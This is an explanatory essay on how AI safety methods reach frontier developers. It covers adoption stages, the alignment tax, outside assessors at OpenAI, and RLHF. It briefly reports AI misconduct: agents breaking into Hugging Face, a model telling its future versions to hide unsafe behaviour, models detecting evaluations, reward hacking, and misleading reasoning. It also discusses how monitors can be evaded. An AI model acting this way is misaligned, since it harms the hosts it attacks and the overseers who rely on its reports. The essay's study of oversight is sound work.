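# Why AI safety research often fails to reach the developers of frontier models

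## What counts as safety research reaching practice?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems cause harm, through misuse or malfunction, and how to prevent it. Universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies and AI companies publish it. But only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. These frontier developers decide which published methods go into the systems people use.

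Some safety methods are used much more widely than others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that developers of almost all leading models use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and then train it to withstand the attacks. It reports little use in production of interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations, or of formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a model will meet stated conditions. Experts disagree about how promising either is. Explaining these differences requires knowing where research could enter a model's development and what should count as use.

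### The stages of making and running a frontier model

Bengio and colleagues divide the work into six stages, which in practice overlap. In the first, staff gather text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Safety research can be applied here as a rule about what to leave out, such as virology papers that would help someone build a dangerous pathogen. Filtering works against some unwanted abilities, and it works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. But filters make errors, and running them over a dataset of this size is expensive.

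In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. This makes it hard to introduce outside research during pretraining. A method that has to be present from the start has roughly one chance to be adopted per model, and a mistake is costly to undo.

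Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers train it on good examples and reward the outputs they want, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. This stage needs less computing power than pretraining but a great deal of human labour. Adversarial training is part of this stage, as is machine unlearning, which tries to suppress particular knowledge the model has already acquired.

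Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Others are red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its failures. For example, a company might pay security specialists to spend a week trying to get working malware out of a model that ought to refuse. Researchers can contribute questions, attack techniques, or ways of telling whether a model has detected that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues say such detection has become more common.

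GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. When developers assemble such a product, a stage called system integration, they can add classifiers, which are models that sort text or behaviour into classes such as harmful and harmless. For example, a classifier might read every incoming message and block those that ask how to make a nerve agent. Classifiers are one kind of safeguard, which is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful use or behaviour. Suspending the account of a user who runs scams is another. Because a classifier is separate from the main model, engineers can replace it without retraining anything else, so developers can adopt outside research on classifiers much more easily than research on pretraining.

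A company can deploy an AI system internally, for its own staff, or externally, for customers and the public. Little information about internal use is public. Research relevant to internal use includes sandboxing, which confines an AI agent so that its actions cannot reach the outside world, and methods for checking one AI system's supervision of another. Such checks are already needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations.

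After releasing a model, developers monitor it for signs of malicious use, and they can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They also keep adjusting the model, so a safety method that was not included at launch can still be added in an update.

### From citation to standard practice

People may mean very different things when they say a company "uses" a piece of research. The table lists five steps, each with a hypothetical method that has reached that step but gone no further.

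| Step | What the developer does | Hypothetical method at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Staff mention the work in a paper or in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model | A technique for proving properties of small networks appears in a company paper's account of related work |
| Tried internally | A team runs the method on a company model to see what happens | Two engineers spend a month on an unlearning algorithm and shelve it |
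| Used in tests | Results from the method inform the assessment of a model | A set of 500 questions that detects flattery joins the checks before release |
| Used in training or deployment of one model | The method shapes a model or system that people rely on | A fraud classifier runs alongside one model, and the company drops it when the successor arrives |
| Kept as standard | The method carries over to each new model without a fresh argument for it | A filter removes abuse imagery from every new training dataset |

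Adoption here means regular use in training, testing or deploying a frontier model. A citation or a single trial does not count. Use in only one model is harder to classify. The fraud classifier in the table may have handled millions of conversations, which is regular use, but its disappearance suggests that the company never came to depend on it. It seems fair to count it as adoption, but as weaker evidence than a method that has stayed in use across several models.

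The steps rank methods by how much depends on them, and a method need not pass through them in order. Some methods should not reach the last step. A benchmark, for example, is meant for testing and loses much of its value if its questions leak into the training data, so the best outcome is that developers keep it as a standard test.

Influence is also hardest to trace in testing. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, cites interview research by Hardy and colleagues in which practitioners often developed internal evaluation tools that they considered more relevant than public benchmarks but rarely shared. It is therefore hard to tell whether a public benchmark that no company runs supplied the idea for a private one.

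### Methods and findings

The examples so far have been methods, meaning procedures, datasets or software that others can copy. Research also produces findings about how models behave, and a finding can change practice even when developers adopt no method from the research.

Safety research can reach practice by leading a developer to avoid a training method. Bengio and colleagues report that monitoring a model's chain of thought is an effective way to spot flaws in its reasoning, but that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. A developer that takes this seriously avoids rewarding the model for how its reasoning looks, which keeps the monitor more useful. Counting the techniques in the company's training process would miss this influence, because the research changed a training decision without adding a technique.

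Other findings don't specify what a developer should do. For example, research shows that training on human approval can make models pander to users. One company might respond by changing its instructions to raters, another by adding a test, and a third by holding back a release. These responses share no code and may not cite the research. The same steps still apply to findings, with some adjustment. Instead of testing a method internally, a company tries to reproduce the result, and instead of making a method standard, it adopts a standing rule, which may prohibit something. But credit is harder to assign, since a company may have noticed the same behaviour in its own models before anyone published.

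### Four reasons for leaving a method out

When a developer does not use a published method, the explanation usually falls under one of these heads:

1. The method does not work well enough.
2. It works but costs too much.
3. It works at a cost the developer could bear, and nobody takes it up.
4. Its inventors designed it for systems that do not yet exist.

A developer that doesn't use unlearning or mathematical proofs of safety is not ignoring a solved problem. Unlearning does not yet work well enough. According to Bengio and colleagues, current algorithms can fail to suppress the targeted knowledge robustly and can damage other abilities. Mathematical proofs of safety assume that conditions in testing match those in deployment, and they do not scale to large models.

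Cost needs a more careful definition. The usual term is alignment tax, meaning what a safety method costs in compute, delay, money or lost capability compared with leaving it out. If a model solves 80 of 100 programming problems before safety training and 77 afterwards, it has paid a tax of three problems. Researchers often restrict the term to that last kind of cost. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives it as a subtraction:

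tax = general test score before safety training − general test score after it

This measure is easy to compute, but a developer can lower the tax simply by doing less safety training. Canale (2026), in the single-author preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, avoids this by fixing the safety target first. The tax is then the capability lost in bringing the model down to a stated rate of violations, expressed either as a drop on a fixed set of tests or as the equivalent amount of training compute. This makes methods comparable because they all have to reach the same level of safety.

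Whether safety work must reduce a model's performance is an empirical question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes a loss in its definition, under which safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". That is too strong, because Canale's review of earlier work includes a case in which training on human feedback made smaller models less capable but improved the general test scores of larger ones. Test scores also don't measure drawbacks that arise outside the model. A classifier that reads every message doesn't change the main model's abilities, but it adds computation to every conversation and may block harmless requests.

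*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, starts from a simple model in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. If this model is right, an unused method needs either to reduce risk more for the usefulness it sacrifices or to find a developer willing to give up more usefulness.

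The essay then argues that this picture is often wrong. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will choose measures that satisfy those people, who may have different beliefs about what makes a system safe. Its choice then depends not only on cost but also on whether the demand is easy to understand, which groups happen to like it, and whether anyone can verify that the company has complied. The argument is conceptual and includes no data on actual decisions. Still, it gives a good reason to keep "too expensive" apart from "affordable and unused", since a company could pass over a cheap and effective method for a weaker one with better-placed supporters. The essay also reports that staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions, so outsiders may see indifference where staff see a method that costs too much.

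Child safety is mostly a case of affordable methods that too few people use. Casper and colleagues call the science comparatively mature and say the main constraints are a lack of standardisation, adoption and safeguards that others cannot easily remove. Making safeguards hard to remove is partly an unsolved technical problem, so low uptake is not the whole explanation. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, reports that safety tools often duplicate one another and do not work together, and that the lack of standards adds to development time and so to the cost of deploying safety measures. A tool that is free to download may take weeks to fit into a company's software. One way to tell whether cost is the obstacle is to ask whether the developer would use the tool if somebody else did this work.

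Much safety research for future systems concerns supervising AI that is more capable than its human overseers, and developers cannot regularly apply a method to a system they do not yet have. But research that no developer could use when it was published can gain users within a few model generations. Casper and colleagues describe AI behaviour that undermines human control, including awareness of being evaluated, as already a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

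### Innovation problems and adoption problems

The four reasons call for different remedies, and a distinction in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) helps to sort them. The paper compares twelve AI companies' frontier safety frameworks, the written policies that link dangerous capability levels to required safeguards, with risk management in industries such as aviation, banking and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%, while a company that matched the best commitment of any peer on every point would have scored 54%.

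AI companies fell furthest short of the best available commitments in risk governance, which includes board risk committees, dedicated risk officers and internal audit. Other industries have had these for decades. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be an adoption problem, where mature practices exist but companies don't use them. Even the best commitments were weak in risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is tolerable and measuring whether a model exceeds that level. This could be an innovation problem, where there is no mature method to adopt.

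A method has an innovation problem if it does not work well enough or, for now, if the systems it is meant for do not exist yet. It has an adoption problem if it works and is affordable but nobody uses it. High cost can be either kind of problem, depending on whether the realistic remedy is a cheaper version or a developer willing to pay. The distinction matters because further research does little for a method that already works but goes unused. Casper and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they conclude that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

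Telling these problems apart in a given case is harder than defining them. Use by a competitor is probably the best single clue. Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment to a measure counts against claims that the measure is impractical or premature. They also caution that a practice that suits one company may not transfer to another, that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out, and that a written commitment may not match what a company does.

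## What do developers use, and how can outsiders know?

A competitor's use of a method is a good clue that the method is practical, but outsiders first have to find out whether the competitor uses it. They normally can't inspect a frontier developer's training code or monitoring, so they rely on what the company publishes, what visitors and former staff report, and how the finished model behaves.

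### Evidence of use, from strongest to weakest

The strongest evidence outsiders have is usually a developer's specific statement that it uses a method in production, for example, that activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states) screen every conversation in a named product. Employees would know if this were false, and customers or regulators could hold the company to it. But even if the statement is true, the probes might not cover the company's own staff, they might miss half of the dangerous conversations, and engineers might switch them off six months later. A vague claim to build on interpretability research proves almost nothing, because one abandoned trial would make it true.

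System cards are good evidence that a company ran a particular test on a particular model, since they usually give the results. But the company chooses what goes into them, and they describe a model around the time of its release. A safeguard may be missing from a card because the developer added it later, wanted to hide it from attackers, or used it so routinely that nobody thought to mention it.

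A method's absence from a system card is evidence that the developer doesn't use it, but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often developers mention the methods they use. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to use or not use a certain filter, and then finds no mention of it. If developers mention such filters 60% of the time when they use them, and never otherwise, the probability of use falls from 50% to 29%. If they mention them only 10% of the time, it falls to just 47%. Companies have more reason to advertise a safeguard that reassures customers and doesn't help attackers, so failure to mention one is stronger evidence that they don't use it.

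An outside assessor who could read the code, the logs and the staff's messages would be a more reliable source than the company itself. In practice, assessors are less reliable sources because companies decide what they see. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four models for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Outside assessments vary enough in depth that AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has defined four levels of assurance for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

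Former staff can describe things that no company would publish. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, wrote of seeing outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. The newsletter thezvi quotes the account, which is useful because neither side of such a negotiation would normally discuss it. But former employees know only one part of a large company, and only up to the time they left. They may also be bound by confidentiality or have a grievance. Several independent accounts that agree on a detail are much stronger evidence than one.

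A model's behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. If a chatbot refuses to write malware, the user can't tell whether the refusal came from post-training, from a classifier that read the request first, or from a line in the product's written instructions. Souly and colleagues had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. A good result on such a test doesn't show which training method produced it. It may not even predict behaviour outside the test, particularly if the models can tell an evaluation from real use, which was Souly and colleagues' second question.

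### Why companies keep their practice secret

Some of the secrecy is commercial. A company that finds a cheaper way to screen conversations saves money on each one, and publishing the method would let its rivals save too. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how models behave, agreed in November 2026 to assess some of OpenAI's safety tests from inside the company. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI may ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information from the resulting report.

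Security is a more respectable reason for secrecy. Anyone who knows exactly what a monitor looks for can evade it more easily, so a developer that published every detail would weaken its own defences. Tests also lose value when their contents leak. MINT Research reports that MLCommons, which produces the AILuminate safety benchmark, administers it privately and keeps some prompts in reserve. It also reports that Google DeepMind staff present Google's inability to see the evaluator's prompts as a strength. Developers have the same reason to keep their internal tests private.

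Legal exposure is harder to document because companies don't announce that they kept quiet on a lawyer's advice, but they have a clear incentive to do so. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general counted 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control", including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a company has described a safeguard in public, a plaintiff can accuse it of running that safeguard badly. A record of a safeguard that the company tested and rejected could be even more awkward. Disclosure laws create some pressure to publish this information anyway.

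These reasons would explain much of the companies' silence even if they were using everything researchers had given them. Some safety work does stay inside companies. Transluce says it will review "select, non-public internal evaluations" that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. An outsider counting public benchmarks would have missed these tests. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI also forbids it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

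Companies do publish some unflattering findings. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI itself reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. It would be wrong to assume that unpublished material is either damaging or reassuring.

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academics at Stanford and elsewhere regularly score AI developers on how much they disclose. The 2025 edition found that developers had on average become less transparent since the 2024 edition. They disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens to their models after release. The Index scores disclosure, not safety, so a company with a poor score may have excellent safeguards. But less disclosure makes estimates of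 the gap between research and practice less certain, particularly for safeguards that operate after release.

### How large is the gap?

The broadest estimate still comes from Bengio and colleagues, who contrast the near-universal use of adversarial training with the little use made of interpretability and formal verification. More than 100 experts guided their work, and the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so people who knew what happens inside these companies had a chance to object. But "little use" is a judgement, not a count, and it dates from February 2026. Activation probes, which grew out of interpretability, are a partial exception.

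*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys defences for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and operating other software. It covers 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems (including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus) and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. It sorts one group of defences into five families by how they keep the agent's actions in line with the user's wishes, and counts the papers and production systems in each.

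| Family of defences | How it works | Papers | Systems (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The user sets limits, such as which folders the agent may open | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | The agent asks before a sensitive action | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | The user writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling | The user marks data sources as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
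| Intent anchoring | A model checks each action against the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues found no systems that use trust labelling or intent anchoring, so research and practice do differ for those two families, but not for agent security research as a whole. Policy specification has the most papers, and 14 systems use it. If no paper is counted in more than one family, 22 of the 35 papers concern families that are in use and 13 concern families that are not. These counts don't support Wang and colleagues' description of the unused families as the ones academics study most.

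In another respect, the table makes the gap look too small. Much of the research on policy specification develops formal languages, in which rules have exact meanings and separate software can enforce them. Production systems mostly let users write rules in ordinary English and rely on the agent to interpret them, so an attacker who misleads the agent may also undermine its reading of the rules. Wang and colleagues compare this reliance on the agent to asking it to promise to behave. The table counts a system that accepts such rules as using policy specification, even though the system may use nothing from the 13 papers.

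Wang and colleagues based their count on public documentation, engineering blogs and system cards, and they acknowledge that companies may run mechanisms they have not disclosed. A check that compares an agent's actions with the user's request would be invisible to the user, so public documents could easily omit it. The safest reading of "zero" is therefore that none of the 21 systems publicly documents such a check. The sample also includes products from start-ups and open-source communities, so a percentage of the 21 systems is not a percentage of frontier developers.

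The popularity of permission prompts is weak evidence that people make more reliable security decisions than automated checks. Wang and colleagues draw this conclusion because many teams, working independently, kept a person in charge of those decisions. They treat this as close to a natural experiment and infer that the teams learned from experience. But permission prompts are also familiar from phones and web browsers, are easy to build, and move part of the responsibility for a mistake to the user who clicked "allow". Any of these could explain their popularity. The paper also describes how badly the prompts can work, since a single request to restructure some login code can produce dozens of them, and people who face that many stop reading.

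One comparison in the paper is more useful than the totals for finding neglected methods. A research system called RTBAS asks for approval only when an action looks risky. In controlled experiments it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, yet Wang and colleagues found no production system that had adopted this approach. Developers may be neglecting a good method with little downside, but it may also perform worse on real traffic, which the experiments could not rule out.

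Publication counts measure what researchers choose to work on, not what developers use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues analysed the 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, comparing five AI companies with six universities. They found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while attention to problems that arise in deployment, such as bias, had declined. They also found little work on high-risk uses such as healthcare and finance.

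For some problems in deployment, developers may have few published methods to adopt, rather than a ready supply that they ignore. Outside researchers often can't fill this gap because the companies hold most of the data on how people use their models. The companies may also study these problems without publishing the results, and that work would not show up in a count of papers.

An older count shows the same difficulty. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. They also considered how strong an incentive the companies had to pursue each approach, because companies may have good reasons not to publish some safety research. The count covers a period before agents became major products.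 It also doesn't measure use, since a company's product teams can decline a published technique or use an unpublished one.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Better answers would have to come from people who can look inside the companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for claims about a model's safety. But until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that serious harm can occur while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on procedures that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where a model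 runs and what staff do after an alarm.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let a small outside team investigate on its premises, including two people from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team had six days there over three visits, and so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement it considered worse than a human researcher's. Anthropic then pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with an employee's access. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access".

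On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors missed | One run at first; a broader test of the monitors depends on further agreement |
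| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a longer assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The access goes well beyond finished models. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by ITPro, lists intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each assessor receives what its task requires. Transluce will be able to read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. It takes no payment from OpenAI and will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

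Apollo also faces considerable restrictions. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Under terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement.

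Critics immediately said that this was less than Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports the objections of Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

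Some of these critics have reasons to be hostile. Korbak had lost his job, and Mother Jones, which questioned the assessors' independence, has a parent organisation that is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the criticism about access is well founded. Transluce, which accepted the terms and has an interest in the pilot's success, also states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.

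The questions assessors ask matter as much as their access in finding out which safety methods OpenAI uses. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None is designed to record which published methods the company has adopted, either. The assessors may still learn some of this. Transluce, for instance, can hardly judge the coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests without finding out what they are, although redactions may limit what the public learns.

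By early December, one of the assessors, Apollo, was in open dispute with OpenAI. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale expected Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company planned to give at the start. He said assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

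Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell how much of the disagreement is about firm limits and how much is about terms still being negotiated. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

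## Do developers take up only the safety methods that improve the product?

The best-documented case of adoption is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as safety research and became a normal part of building chatbots. It also made models far more pleasant to use, so some people suspect that developers take up safety research only when it helps them sell their products.

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that developers adopt only the safety methods that improve the product. A weaker and more plausible claim is that a method's commercial usefulness predicts its adoption better than its safety benefit does. If so, a developer would choose a commercially useful method that slightly reduces risk over one that reduces risk much more but is less useful commercially.

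A safety method should count as improving the product only if users prefer the resulting model or the model costs less to make. If avoiding lawsuits and bad press also counted, almost anything a company does would qualify, and almost no evidence could count against the claim that developers take up only the methods that improve the product.

A good test would be to collect every safety method published in a given year, have people rate each one for safety benefit and commercial value without knowing whether developers adopted it, and then compare the ratings with what was adopted. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The most useful cases are methods that offer much more of one than the other, because developers might adopt a method that offers both for either reason.

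Research spending is a poor substitute for such a test. Of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, 39% were about improving human feedback, which has obvious commercial value, and 24% were about interpretability, which had much less. Companies will evidently pay for some research that doesn't improve their products, but paying a few researchers is much cheaper than changing what customers get.

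### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

It is hard to write a formula for what people want from an AI system, but people can often tell which of two attempts is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by having people compare short clips of the agents' behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours.

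Paul Christiano had a safety reason for working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalls that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it was practical so that researchers could move on to the harder problem of supervising AI whose actions people can't easily evaluate. A first attempt with language models in 2017 did not look promising. An OpenAI team completed its first language model project in 2019, and some of its members later began applying the method to OpenAI's products.

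The result was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps, for which they hired about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score.
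3. The team used reinforcement learning to train the first model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, on about 31,000 further prompts.

The usual formula for a reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without a person reading them.

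The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples.

The improvement also cost little compared with training GPT-3. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). The first step of InstructGPT's training took 4.9 and the final reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. These figures leave out the contractors' wages and any failed experiments, but Ouyang and colleagues say that the total cost including these was still only a fraction of GPT-3's.

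InstructGPT had an alignment tax, meaning that its alignment training lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension tests and French-to-English translation. The team recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. With this change the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but still did worse on translation and on two reading tests. Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

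The safety gains were less consistent than the gains in usefulness. In tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer without that request, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for toxicity. It showed no improvement on tests of bias. In most cases it would follow an instruction even if doing so could cause harm, so its improved ability to follow instructions also made it more useful to malicious users.

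In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. Developers also use AI judges and run reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Much of this newer training is meant to make models more capable, and it creates its own safety problems, such as reward hacking.

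### Constitutional AI made training cheaper and answers less evasive

In the same year, Anthropic found a way to avoid much of the human labour. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They then told the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. In one example, the model recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised this as an invasion of privacy and rewrote the answer to advise against it. The team trained the model on the rewritten answers.

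In a second stage, the model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons about harmlessness, while people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness. The process otherwise resembled InstructGPT's.

Human feedback training typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, while this constitution had only about ten principles. Bai and colleagues give no cost in dollars, but one of their stated aims was to avoid collecting new labels whenever the training objective changed. A company that wants its model to be franker about the side effects of medicines, for example, can edit a sentence in the constitution and have the model redo the comparisons, instead of instructing its contractors again and collecting new comparisons from them. The time this saves probably matters more to a frontier developer than the savings on wages.

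The method also fixed a fault that users disliked. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation, because contractors had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain its objections instead. People who compared the two models judged the new one less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Anthropic later used the method for its Claude models, but since it was cheaper, safer and more pleasant for users, we can't tell from its adoption which advantage mattered most.

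Two related ideas, debate and iterated amplification, did not reach products as quickly. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, developers train a new model to imitate a person assisted by many copies of an older one. Both are meant to help people supervise AI that they can't evaluate unaided. Delaney and colleagues judged in 2024 that both methods were too early in their development to help deployed systems, and so did less for companies' reputations. This fits the claim that usefulness drives adoption, but a safety-minded developer would also have left out methods that weren't ready.

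### Did human feedback make AI safer or only sell it faster?

Christiano defends his work on human feedback on the grounds that researchers need basic solutions before they can study harder problems. Debate and similar proposals also have to learn from expensive judgements, so they use many of the same methods. Building something that worked taught researchers how to implement such ideas and let them see real failures instead of arguing about imagined ones. He also argued that human feedback had only a small effect on the speed of AI progress, and that others would have developed it once it mattered commercially.

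His critics thought the commercial effect was much larger. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter argued that human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he said he had seen only modest differences between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with a reward model. This is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI may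 have changed other things between the two models.

The critic believed that Microsoft had built its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, without full human feedback training, and that its erratic behaviour showed how much a commercial product needed the method. But this account of Sydney's training was another commenter's guess, and others blamed poor training data for the behaviour.

The two disagreed less once they put numbers on their views. The critic estimated total AI investment at between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to that. He guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the critic guessed closer to eight to sixteen weeks. Neither could measure this, and the effect of releasing ChatGPT is not the same as the effect of human feedback. The critic was also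 more worried that ChatGPT had brought less careful companies into the race.

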